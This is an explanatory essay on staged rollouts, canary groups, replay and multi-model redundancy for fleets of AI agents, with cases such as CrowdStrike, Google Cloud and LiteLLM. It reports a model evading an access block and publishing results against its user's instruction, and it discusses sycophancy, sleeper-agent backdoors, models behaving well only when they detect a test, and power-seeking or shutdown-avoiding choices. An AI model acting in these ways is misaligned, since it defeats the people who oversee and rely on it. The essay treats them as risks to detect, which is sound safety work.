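Gandalf's users also doubted it at first. When it stopped one update in the canary environment, the team responsible for the update considered the failures irrelevant, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again in the pilot environment, and this time the team investigated and found the fault in its own software.

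### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at about 8.5 million. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February, the company added a new type of detection rule to its Falcon sensor, the program that runs on customers' computers. The definition of these rules listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the test rules and the first released rules accepted any value for the 21st input. A rule released on 19 July was the first to require a specific value there. The sensor tried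 to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the rule because it also expected 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first on its own computers and then to early adopters. Customers could also keep part of their fleet one or two versions behind. But neither precaution covered content updates. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that the faulty file was one of these updates, which the company delivered separately so that it could respond quickly to new threats.

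CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this protected only computers that had not yet received it. The others had to be repaired, at first by hand. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release. For a fault like this, the exposure calculation has to count the time until recovery, not just until rollback.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of those 8.5 million computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staging would probably have worked well here because the fault appeared quickly and was obvious.

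CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a canary group and then to increasingly large groups. It waits after each step and rolls the rule back if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where they receive content updates. The company also corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the sensor from reading beyond them, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

An operator of AI agents could make the same mistake by staging new models but sending a revised prompt or shared document to every agent at once. Microsoft releases both code and configuration changes to Azure in phases. The invoice company should test a new payment instruction on a few agents first, even if it changes only one sentence of the prompt.

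### When the update is a new model

Cloud providers offer staged updates for machine-learning models too. With AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production*, a customer can move a small share of traffic to a new model, or move all of it in equal steps. If an alarm goes off during the waiting period, the system automatically switches back to the old model. AWS gives slow responses and high error rates as examples of faults. If a new model approves more forged invoices but answers just as quickly, neither measure will change.

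A new model may also behave slightly differently in many situations instead of failing outright. Suppose the old version mishandles 1% of invoices and the new one 1.5%. The company would need about 7,700 invoices from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A canary group of 10 agents handles that many in four days, but clerks would have to check about 15,400 invoices by hand across the two groups. Detecting a jump from 1% to 20% would take about 40 invoices per group.

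Checking can be difficult even with fewer cases. In 2025, Anthropic reported that minor changes to a research system in which one agent directs several others can cascade into large changes in behaviour. Agents may also take different but equally valid routes to the same goal, so a program can't simply compare their steps. Anthropic used a language model to grade results, but human testers found problems that the automated tests had missed, such as the agents' preference for low-quality websites over academic papers.

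### Copied work

The company can reduce the checking by sending the same invoices to both versions. The old version handles each invoice as usual, while the new one works on a copy and only records what it would have done. Clerks then need to check only the invoices on which the two versions disagree. If that happens on 2% of 7,700 invoices, they check about 150 instead of 15,400. They won't see errors that both versions make, but those errors don't affect which version is better.

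This works well for a single decision and less well for a long task. If the new version would have emailed a supplier, no reply arrives, so the rest of its work can't be compared. The company also has to make sure the new version can't pay anyone by removing its access to the payment system, not just telling it not to pay.

### Long tasks and memory

An agent may be halfway through a task when an update arrives. Anthropic therefore keeps the old and new versions of its research system running side by side and gradually shifts traffic from one to the other. Restate, a company that sells software for long-running programs, recommends that each task stay on the version it started on, with the same prompts, tools and model settings.

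Keeping each task on the version it started with prevents a sudden change mid-task, but it complicates rollback. Tasks that began on a faulty version will continue on it unless the operator stops them. Memory can also carry a fault across versions. If the new version records a false bank account in a supplier's file, agents on the old version may later use it. When both groups share a memory, the canary group can therefore harm the control group, which hides the fault by making their results more alike. Giving the groups separate memories during the waiting period would avoid this.

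### Updates the operator doesn't control

An operator can't stage an update it doesn't know about. If the invoice company requests a model by a general name that always points to the latest version, the developer can change the model behind all 1,000 agents at once. The developer may have tested the change on some of its customers, but their work may not resemble the company's.

If the developer offers fixed model versions, the company can request one and decide when to switch. The hosting systems can still change, though, and bugs in those systems made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The company could detect such changes by giving its agents the same set of checked invoices every day. If the results worsen in a week when the company has changed nothing, the developer or the hosting platform is probably the cause.

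The company could also keep 200 agents one version behind permanently. If a fault in the new version appears only after the rollout has ended, those agents can keep working, and the company can move the others back to a version it knows still works with its current tools. But a fifth of the fleet would always lack the latest improvements and security fixes. The older version also offers little protection against weaknesses that both versions share. In the misconduct benchmark, models from the same family broke rules in largely the same scenarios, and successive versions of one model may be at least as similar.

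### OpenAI's internal pause in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited release that revealed faults the company's tests had missed. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, it got past a block on outside access and published its results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only on an internal channel.

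OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. On 20 July, several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access.

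The case supports using a canary group, since a small number of users found faults that the tests had missed. But OpenAI doesn't say how many people had access, how long the faults went unnoticed or how often they occurred, so the exposure calculation can't be applied. The pause also couldn't undo what the model had already done. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published results, but other people had already seen and built on them.

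That incident was fairly harmless, but a small group of agents can do serious damage if it has broad access. Most of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ran a research model that only OpenAI was using. Limiting who can use a model doesn't limit what its agents can reach, so a canary group also needs narrow permissions.

### Early access for selected customers

Developers can use the same approach outside the company by offering a new model to selected customers first. This works as a staged rollout if the purpose is to find faults. The developer then needs early customers whose work resembles that of later ones, and it should widen access once those customers stop finding serious problems. A developer that limits access to prevent misuse instead needs customers it trusts with a dangerous ability, such as finding security flaws, and it may keep the restriction even if the model works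 perfectly.

A release can serve both purposes, but a group chosen for trustworthiness may be a poor sample for finding faults. If security firms have used a model for a month without trouble, the invoice company learns little from that about how the model reads invoices, so the company should still begin with 10 of its own agents.

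## Which failures does a staged rollout miss?

An update can run in the canary group without a single failure and still fail later across the whole fleet. The group may never meet the condition that triggers the fault, or the operator may be measuring something the fault doesn't affect.

### What a clean trial proves

Suppose each task fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tasks all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

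(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Drug researchers use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient had during a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

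If an operator has 100,000 agents that each do 100 tasks a day, a 1% canary group of 1,000 agents does 100,000 tasks a day. Three days without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. But the full fleet does 10 million tasks a day, so a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would still mean 100 failures a day.

A larger fleet doesn't improve this result. The canary group does more tasks, but so does the rest of the fleet, and the bound on the full fleet's daily failures is always 3 divided by the product of the canary group's share of the fleet and the number of days. For the invoice company, 10 agents handle 6,000 invoices in three days, which gives a bound of 1 in 2,000. At 200,000 invoices a day, that is again up to 100 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, an operator would have to run the update on 10% of its fleet for 30 days.

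The rule also assumes that the operator notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If people check only 1% of the canary group's 300,000 tasks and find no failures, n is 3,000 and the bound rises to 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 failures a day across the fleet.

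### Many tasks on few days

The true failure rate can be much higher, because tasks on the same day aren't independent. Suppose a trigger arises on one day in 200, such as a bank holiday in one country but not another, and the new version fails on every task that day. The chance that a three-day trial includes such a day is 1 − 0.995³, or 1.5%, however many tasks the canary group does. For this kind of fault, the operator has three independent observations instead of 300,000. The long-run failure rate is 0.5%, 500 times the bound the operator calculated.

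*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) raises the same problem within a single agent's work. Each step depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical guarantees for independent trials don't apply.

### Why a canary group misses a failure

| Cause | Example at the invoice company | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is absent from the canary group | None of its 10 agents handles foreign invoices | Choosing agents with unusual work, replaying past cases |
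| The trigger reaches the whole fleet at once | A new tax year begins after the rollout has ended | Simulated dates, replay, keeping some agents on the old version |
| Harm builds up over weeks | Small errors accumulate in price records | A longer wait, keeping some agents on the old version |
| The effect needs many interacting agents | Agents copy one another's mistakes | Letting canary agents interact, a longer wait at later steps |
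| The chosen measures can't detect the fault | Agents approve doubtful invoices instead of asking | Better measures |
| An agent does something irreversible | An agent publishes the customer database | Narrow permissions, replay without live access |
| The model detects a test | An agent follows the rules only while on trial | Real work, realistic replay |

A randomly chosen canary group may not cover every kind of work. If 20 of the company's 1,000 agents handle foreign invoices, a random group of 10 has an 82% chance of including none of them. The next step, with 100 agents, would probably include one or two, which may be too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

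### A dormant fault at Google Cloud

On 12 June 2025, a fault that had passed through Google's entire staged rollout brought down services in every region of its cloud. The outage disrupted checkout and payment processing at Ventrata, a Google customer whose *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report.

The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check and released it region by region. The rollout didn't reveal the fault because the new code ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during that time. Two weeks later, a policy change with blank fields entered the system. Google copies such data to all regions within seconds, since quotas apply worldwide. The new code couldn't handle the blank fields, and Service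 Control crashed in every region.

Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. In some larger regions, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also disabled Google's page for reporting incidents and some customers' monitoring systems, so these customers got no warning from either.

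Waiting longer between regions would have helped only if the policy change had arrived before the last region had the new code. Google believes a feature flag, a switch that turns on code separately from installing it, would have exposed the fault in staging. It also plans to send out global data in steps, with time to check for problems. Google and CrowdStrike had both staged their code, but Google had not staged the data that activated it and CrowdStrike had not staged its content files.

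An AI model can also contain a dormant fault, but nobody can find it by reading the weights, as they might find a faulty line by reading code. A new version that misreads the dates of a new tax year could pass every stage of a rollout in the autumn, then fail in all 1,000 invoice agents on the same morning.

### When users like the fault

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's small trial missed this fault for a different reason. Users encountered the fault during the trial, but the update looked successful on the metrics OpenAI used.

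OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company ran its usual tests on a new model and then gave it to a small number of users. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. The results were good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

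The rollout took place on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the problem. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update, because it would have measured more precisely how much users liked it. OpenAI had also added users' ratings to the model's training signals, which it thinks probably contributed to the sycophancy. In the trial, OpenAI therefore judged the model partly by the same kind of rating it had trained the model to earn.

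A staged rollout can also miss harm that builds up slowly, since a user may enjoy one flattering answer and still be worse off after a month of them. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good.

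The invoice company could make a similar mistake if it judged a new version by how few invoices the agents pass to clerks. A version that approves doubtful invoices instead of passing them on would look like an improvement.

### Faults that leave no trace in the record

Some faults can't be detected from the agent's own record alone. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents built on seven open models, using tools that returned wrong results without an error message. The agents reported a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. Having a model review the result lowered this only to 73.8%, because a wrong count looks just like a right one.

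An independent check that ran extra queries could reveal the error, but 70.1% of the agents' answers were still wrong after a warning, because the agents tended to give a number anyway. When the prompt allowed them to answer that the count couldn't be determined, that share fell to 18.2%. An operator that compares a canary group with a control group therefore needs at least one measure from outside the agents' records. The invoice company could compare payments with suppliers' own statements.

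### Harm that grows, spreads or can't be undone

Small errors may be harmless until they accumulate. Suppose the invoice company's new version raises a recorded price by 0.1% every working day through a rounding error. After three working days, the price is 0.3% too high, which clerks would hardly notice, but after 60 it is 6.2% too high. If the company's alarm goes off at 1%, the trial has to last ten working days to detect the fault.

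Other failures depend on how many agents have the update. Suppose that agents on the new version copy mistakes from one another, and that each mistake would lead to three more if the whole fleet had the update. With 1% of the fleet updated, each mistake leads to only 0.03 more, so it stays isolated. At 10% the figure is 0.3, but at 50% it is 1.5, so mistakes multiply. Computer worms spread by the same arithmetic. The invoice company would see nothing unusual among its first 100 agents, then a sudden surge of errors among the next 500.

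The company could look for this earlier by letting the canary agents exchange messages only with one another, so that every agent they contact has the new version. This test wouldn't reveal effects that depend on the number of agents. For example, ten agents trading shares can't move a price as much as 1,000 can.

Staged rollouts also handle irreversible acts poorly, because a trial on live systems can reveal such an act only if an agent commits it. Suppose the operator with 100,000 agents tries a version that leaks customer data on 1 task in a million. The canary group has a 26% chance of causing at least one leak in its 300,000 tasks. If it causes none, the trial looks clean, the operator updates the fleet, and the agents cause about ten leaks on the first full day. Rollback can't undo a leak, so the operator has to limit what the agents can reach before the trial starts.

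### Models that hide a behaviour

A model might also behave well throughout the trial because its harmful behaviour depends on a signal that hasn't appeared. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed this is possible by deliberately training such models. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the models were helpful during testing but behaved harmfully in a certain context, such as when their instructions mentioned a particular year. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the hidden behaviour. A mention of the year wouldn't look suspicious, and a canary group would encounter it only when that year came.

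Researchers have since detected such behaviour in models like these using simple classifiers, described in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The classifiers use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is about to misbehave. The researchers built them from general question-and-answer pairs, such as asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous and supplying "yes" or "no", and didn't need to know the trigger. Given one prompt that sets off the behaviour and one that doesn't, the classifiers ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time.

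Other methods search for the trigger itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a hidden fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be around 20% by the rule of three. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner doesn't examine an agent's memory or surrounding software. The same paper notes that a specialised form of training has made hidden behaviour easier to remove, even when the trigger is unknown.

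*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a more indirect way to find hidden triggers. For a model that misbehaves when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment", the method found a group of prompts about being deployed. None of them set off the behaviour, but the researchers could tell from them what the trigger was about. The result suggests that a canary group could receive many prompts close to a trigger without a failure.

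Researchers planted the hidden behaviour in all these experiments. Anthropic calls it an open question whether the same classifiers would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. These methods also generally need access to the model's weights or internal activity, so a company that rents a closed model can't use them and has to rely on the developer.

A model may also respond to general signs that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of records from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The most obvious clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file with a name like "solution".

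Canary groups have an advantage here because they do real work. The operator can lose this advantage by treating the group differently, for example by telling the agents in their prompt that they are on trial.

### Waiting longer and choosing unusual work

The simplest response is to run the trial for longer. This works well for harm that builds up, such as the rounding error, and for faults that appear some days after an update, but poorly for rare triggers. If a trigger arises on one day in 200, a 30-day trial has a 14% chance of encountering it, and a 90-day trial has a 36% chance. Reaching a 95% chance takes 598 days, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model. A longer trial also delays any security fixes in the update, and it wouldn't have helped OpenAI as long as the faulty behaviour scored well on its metrics.

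An operator can instead put more agents that do unusual work in the canary group. The invoice company could take five of its 10 canary agents from the 20 that handle foreign invoices. That would raise their share of the group from an expected 2% to 50%, and the company would soon see whether the new version has trouble with foreign invoices. The control group needs the same mixture.

The group's average failure rate no longer applies to the whole fleet, but the company can correct for this. If the new version fails on 4% of foreign invoices and no others, and all agents handle the same number of invoices, the canary group's failure rate is 2%, while the fleet's would be 0.02 × 4%, or 0.08%. The method covers only the kinds of unusual invoices that the company thinks of. The company might balance countries and currencies but overlook the one supplier that sends handwritten bills.

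### Replaying past work

Replaying past records exposes a new version to rare conditions sooner than a live trial would. If the invoice company has kept three years of records, a condition that arises on one day in 200 has probably occurred five or six times. The company can run the new version on those days' invoices, with no access to the payment system, and compare its decisions with the clerks'.

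Williams and colleagues tested a form of replay on four ChatGPT models that OpenAI had already released. They cut off conversations with an earlier model after a user's message, had the newer model write the next reply, and measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total. They fixed their predictions for the newest model, GPT-5.4, before looking at its behaviour in real use, but worked in hindsight for the other three. When the rate of some misbehaviour in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour where they could compare replay with prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, replay was right 92% of the time and the chosen prompts 54%.

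For GPT-5.4, the rates predicted by replay were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, which engineers can reduce.

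Replaying past conversations can still miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. This still doesn't catch failures caused by news events, new tools or new uses that the old conversations don't contain.

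Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on things that change. The purchase order an agent looked up last March may no longer exist, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to imitate the tools' replies to coding agents. At first, a judge model mistook the imitation for the real record only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original record, the code, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services, the judge was fooled 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing.

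The digital bank Nubank uses a simpler version for its customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that its engineers can simulate 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and that this caught faulty tool calls before customers saw them. In the simulation, tools that would change something return made-up replies, so lasting changes to records and other side effects aren't tested. The simulation would miss the invoice company's rounding error because each conversation starts afresh.

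### Simulated dates and a permanent old version

An operator can test some triggers before they arise. The invoice company could tell copies of its agents that today is the last day of the tax year, 29 February or a date two years ahead, and give them matching invoices. This takes little effort and could expose faults in handling dates, or a hidden behaviour that depends only on the year in the prompt.

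The simulation has to be consistent, though. If the prompt gives one year and the agent's search tool returns news from another, the agent may infer the date from the news or recognise that it is being tested. Simulating a date also doesn't reproduce that day's events. The company can set the clock to the first day of a new tax rule, but it has to guess what suppliers' invoices will look like.

A permanent group on the old version would have helped at Google, where any region without the new quota check would probably have kept working on 12 June. It also serves as a long-term control, so the company can compare price records or supplier complaints after three months instead of three days. The comparison can't show the full effect of interactions between agents, because both groups deal with the same suppliers and markets, so a mistake by one can affect the other.

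### Extrapolating from small samples

Testers can detect signs of some rare failures before they happen. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain question once in 10,000 tries, a tester who asks once will almost certainly see a safe answer, but a tester who can measure the probability of a harmful answer will detect the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used such probabilities to predict failures in a much larger deployment.

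They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. In many sets of queries, the highest scores follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line to a larger n.

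The formula means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest query in 100 and 10⁻³ for the riskiest in 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the pattern continues, it falls to 2.25 for the riskiest query in 10,000, which is a probability of about 1 in 180, and to 1.69 for the riskiest in 100,000, a probability of about 1 in 49.

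Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is. Across all their settings, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

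In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between two actions, one of which would gain power or avoid a shutdown, under up to 100,000 different system prompts. This is closer to an operator's problem, since many prompts can share one model. The average error in the highest predicted probability was 5 percentage points. But the test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently as an agent.

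Measuring small probabilities can take many samples. With 500 attempts, a tester has only a 5% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs only about 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It creates a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collects harmful answers from it, and adjusts for how much less likely the original model is to give them. Creating the unsafe version requires access to the model's internal activity, so the method suits developers and operators of open models.

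Extrapolating from near misses can tighten the bound from the rule of three, because a clean trial with many near misses is more worrying than one with none. This method assumes that the large deployment receives the same kinds of queries as the small test. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the kinds of queries change, and their deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. If a new tax law creates a kind of invoice unlike any in the company's test cases, the forecast doesn't cover it.

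## What does running several models cost?

Running several models lowers the quality of an operator's fleet, because part of it no longer uses the best model. The operator also has to do much of its engineering work more than once, and the system has more parts that can fail. With staged rollout, a fix for a dangerous flaw takes longer to reach most of the fleet.

### How much worse can the second model be?

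Suppose the invoice company's harm grows with the square of the share of the fleet that fails. Its best model fails on a share p₁ of days, and a worse one on a share p₂. If the company splits its fleet evenly between them, a day on which one model fails does a quarter of the harm of a total failure. With b for the probability that both fail on the same day, the expected harm is

(p₁ + p₂)/4 + b/2

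With the better model alone, the expected harm is its failure rate, p₁. If failures are rare and independent, the chance b that both models fail together is tiny, so the split reduces expected harm only if the worse model fails less than about three times as often as the better one. For example, the split lowers expected harm from 1% to about 0.75% when the failure rates are 1% and 2%, but raises it to about 1.25% when they are 1% and 4%.

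Positive correlation makes b larger and lowers the break-even:

| Correlation ρ | How many times as often the second model may fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

At ρ = 0.4, which is about what Kohli measured for errors on individual questions, the models with rates of 1% and 2% give an expected harm of 1.04%, so the company would do slightly better with the first model alone.

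The worse model could also get less than half the work. If the models fail independently, at rates of 1% and 4%, the best share for the worse model is about 20%, which lowers the expected harm to 0.81%. But if their failures are correlated at ρ = 0.4, the best share is only about 5% and the expected harm is 0.99%, barely below the 1% from using the better model alone.

These figures don't include everyday mistakes. If the first model mishandles 1% of invoices on a normal day and the second 1.1%, splitting the invoices evenly between them adds 100 mistakes a day, or about 36,500 a year.

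### Prompts, tests and contracts

A prompt that works on one model may not work on another. IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier* (August 2026) collects interviews about this with analysts and technology executives. Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester warns that even models from the same developer may interpret a prompt differently. For example, a pricing agent might unexpectedly lower an item's price, and the company might suddenly sell 10,000 of them. Kjell Carlsson of Gartner, another research firm, says companies often aren't sure what they would need to move.

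Operators can make switching models easier by preparing for it. The software company 6sense evaluates each new agent in seven areas, and its technology chief says the accumulated tests make changing models a routine check. The company also limits its use of what is hardest to move, such as fine-tuned models, search indexes and prompts adapted to one model's quirks. Gualtieri recommends splitting complicated agents into simple ones with precise prompts, so that different models are more likely to behave alike. That similarity would also remove some of the disagreements between models that can reveal an unclear instruction.

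None of the people in the article gives a measured cost. Tech Trenches, a software engineering blog, lists what an operator needs every month to maintain a tested second model family: prompts tuned for both families, evaluations of both and a second contract. It doesn't give their cost either, so operators have to make their own estimates.

Suppose a second model costs the invoice company £100,000 a year. If both models fail independently on 1% of days, splitting the work evenly between them prevents as much harm as about 1.8 total failures a year would cause. The second model pays for itself if a total failure costs more than about £55,000. This threshold rises to £92,000 if ρ is 0.4, and to £114,000 if the models are independent but the second fails on 2% of days. If failures were ten times rarer in each case, the thresholds would be about ten times higher.

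Much of this cost depends on the number of models and versions, not the number of agents. Two models that each have four new versions a year need eight rounds of testing, whether the company runs 10 agents or 10,000. Its engineers also have to learn how both models behave, and may not learn either one well.

Splitting the work between developers can also raise the price, because the company may lose volume discounts. Suppose each developer gives a 20% discount to customers who use at least £1 million a year at list price. A company with £1.2 million of usage would pay one developer £960,000. If it split that usage equally between two, it would get no discount and pay £240,000 more.

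A second developer would also receive suppliers' names and bank details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a contract with every outside firm that processes personal data on its behalf. Each firm is also another place where data can leak. Emmanuel Frenehard, chief digital officer of the drug company Sanofi, told IT Brew that he had resisted early AI contracts partly because they would have taken in the company's most valuable data.

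### The gateway becomes a shared component

Each extra model brings its own weaknesses, and the software that connects it to the fleet can add more. Operators that use several developers' models often send their agents' requests through a gateway, a program that forwards each request to one of the models. If every agent uses the same gateway, a fault in it can stop them all.

A gateway can still make a fleet more reliable. Suppose each developer's service is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the other, and the gateway is unavailable 0.1% of the time. Agents that rely on one developer without a gateway are down 1% of the time. With two developers and a gateway that switches between them, downtime falls to 0.11%, and the gateway causes about nine tenths of what remains.

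A gateway is also a valuable target for thieves because it often stores the keys to every developer's service. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, was compromised twice in 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) dates the first incident to 24 March, when two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The maintainers say these were available for about 40 minutes, but Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says about three hours. The maintainers checked the last 20 versions and found no sign of tampering. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they released a clean version on 30 March, using a new release process with stronger checks.

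The new process didn't prevent a second incident. Wang (2026), writing for the maintainers in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reports that another compromised version was published on 21 October and traces this to a key that had been exposed since May. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) says the version contained malware that collected cloud logins and keys for AI services. It was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and in ready-to-run packages for about two and a half hours.

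Security firms have tried to estimate the damage. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October version, though one company can account for many downloads. Help Net Security reports that another firm, Hudson Rock, linked data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

If the invoice company had stored both developers' keys in its gateway and installed the October version, the thieves could have taken both at once. Trying the new version on one small group first wouldn't have protected the keys if that group's gateway held them all. Waiting to install it would have helped, because PyPI withdrew the bad versions within hours each time. Tech Trenches recommends installing only a reviewed release and tightly securing the gateway.

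A company that permanently splits its fleet between two developers' models doesn't need a shared gateway. It can connect each half directly to one developer and give that half only that developer's key. The company then has to move agents by hand when a service fails, but an attacker who breaks into one half doesn't get the other half's key.

### When a slow release does more harm than good

Waiting a day to install a new gateway version is sensible if the old one is safe, but if the old one has a dangerous flaw, each day of waiting prolongs the risk.

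Suppose the company gives a new model version to 10, 100, 500 and then all 1,000 agents, with two days between steps. The last 500 agents wait six days, and the average wait is 4.8 days. If the update fixes a weakness that lets through 20 forged invoices a day across the fleet, the delay causes about 96 wrong payments.

A staged rollout therefore does more harm than good if

dF > qS

where d is the average delay in days, F is the daily harm that the update would prevent, q is the probability that the update contains a fault that staging would catch early, and S is the harm that catching it early prevents. In the earlier example of a version that paid 5% of invoices wrongly, staging cut the wrong payments from 2,500 to 25, so S is 2,475. If 2% of updates have such a fault, staging prevents about 50 wrong payments per update on average.

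| Time between steps | Average delay | Wrong payments caused by the delay | Wrong payments prevented on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.6 days | 12 | 50 |
| 1 day | 2.4 days | 48 | 50 |
| 2 days | 4.8 days | 96 | 50 |

The company would do better to update every agent at once than to stage the update in two-day steps. Six-hour steps are best here because they catch the same fault with much less delay. Longer steps are worthwhile only if they catch enough faults that shorter steps would miss, such as one that appears after 30 hours. Staging is worth more than the table shows if harm grows faster than the number of errors.

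The same calculation applies to a safer model. If the old version leaks the customer database once in 100 million invoices and the new one never does, two-day steps add about a 1% chance of a leak. That may be acceptable for one update, but an operator should weigh that risk against the faults the extra time is likely to reveal.

Keeping 200 agents one version behind has a continuing cost, because with the weakness above they would let through four forged invoices a day, or about 360 if the next version arrives after three months. The company can reduce both costs by first guarding against the weakness in another way, such as sending every invoice with changed bank details to a clerk. It could then introduce the new model at its normal pace.

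### Keeping the service running

The clearest benefit of a second model family is that work can continue when the first becomes unavailable. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export directive, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. According to Tech Trenches, Fable 5 had been available for three days, and it took 19 days to return to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Amazon also withdrew both models from its Bedrock service, so using another host didn't help.

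In 19 days, the invoice company's fleet handles 3.8 million invoices. A standby model that mishandles 1.5% of them instead of 1% would make 19,000 more mistakes, but the company could keep paying its suppliers. Unlike a permanent split, a standby doesn't reduce quality while the first model is working. But it doesn't limit a shared mistake that produces no error message, because the operator wouldn't know to switch.

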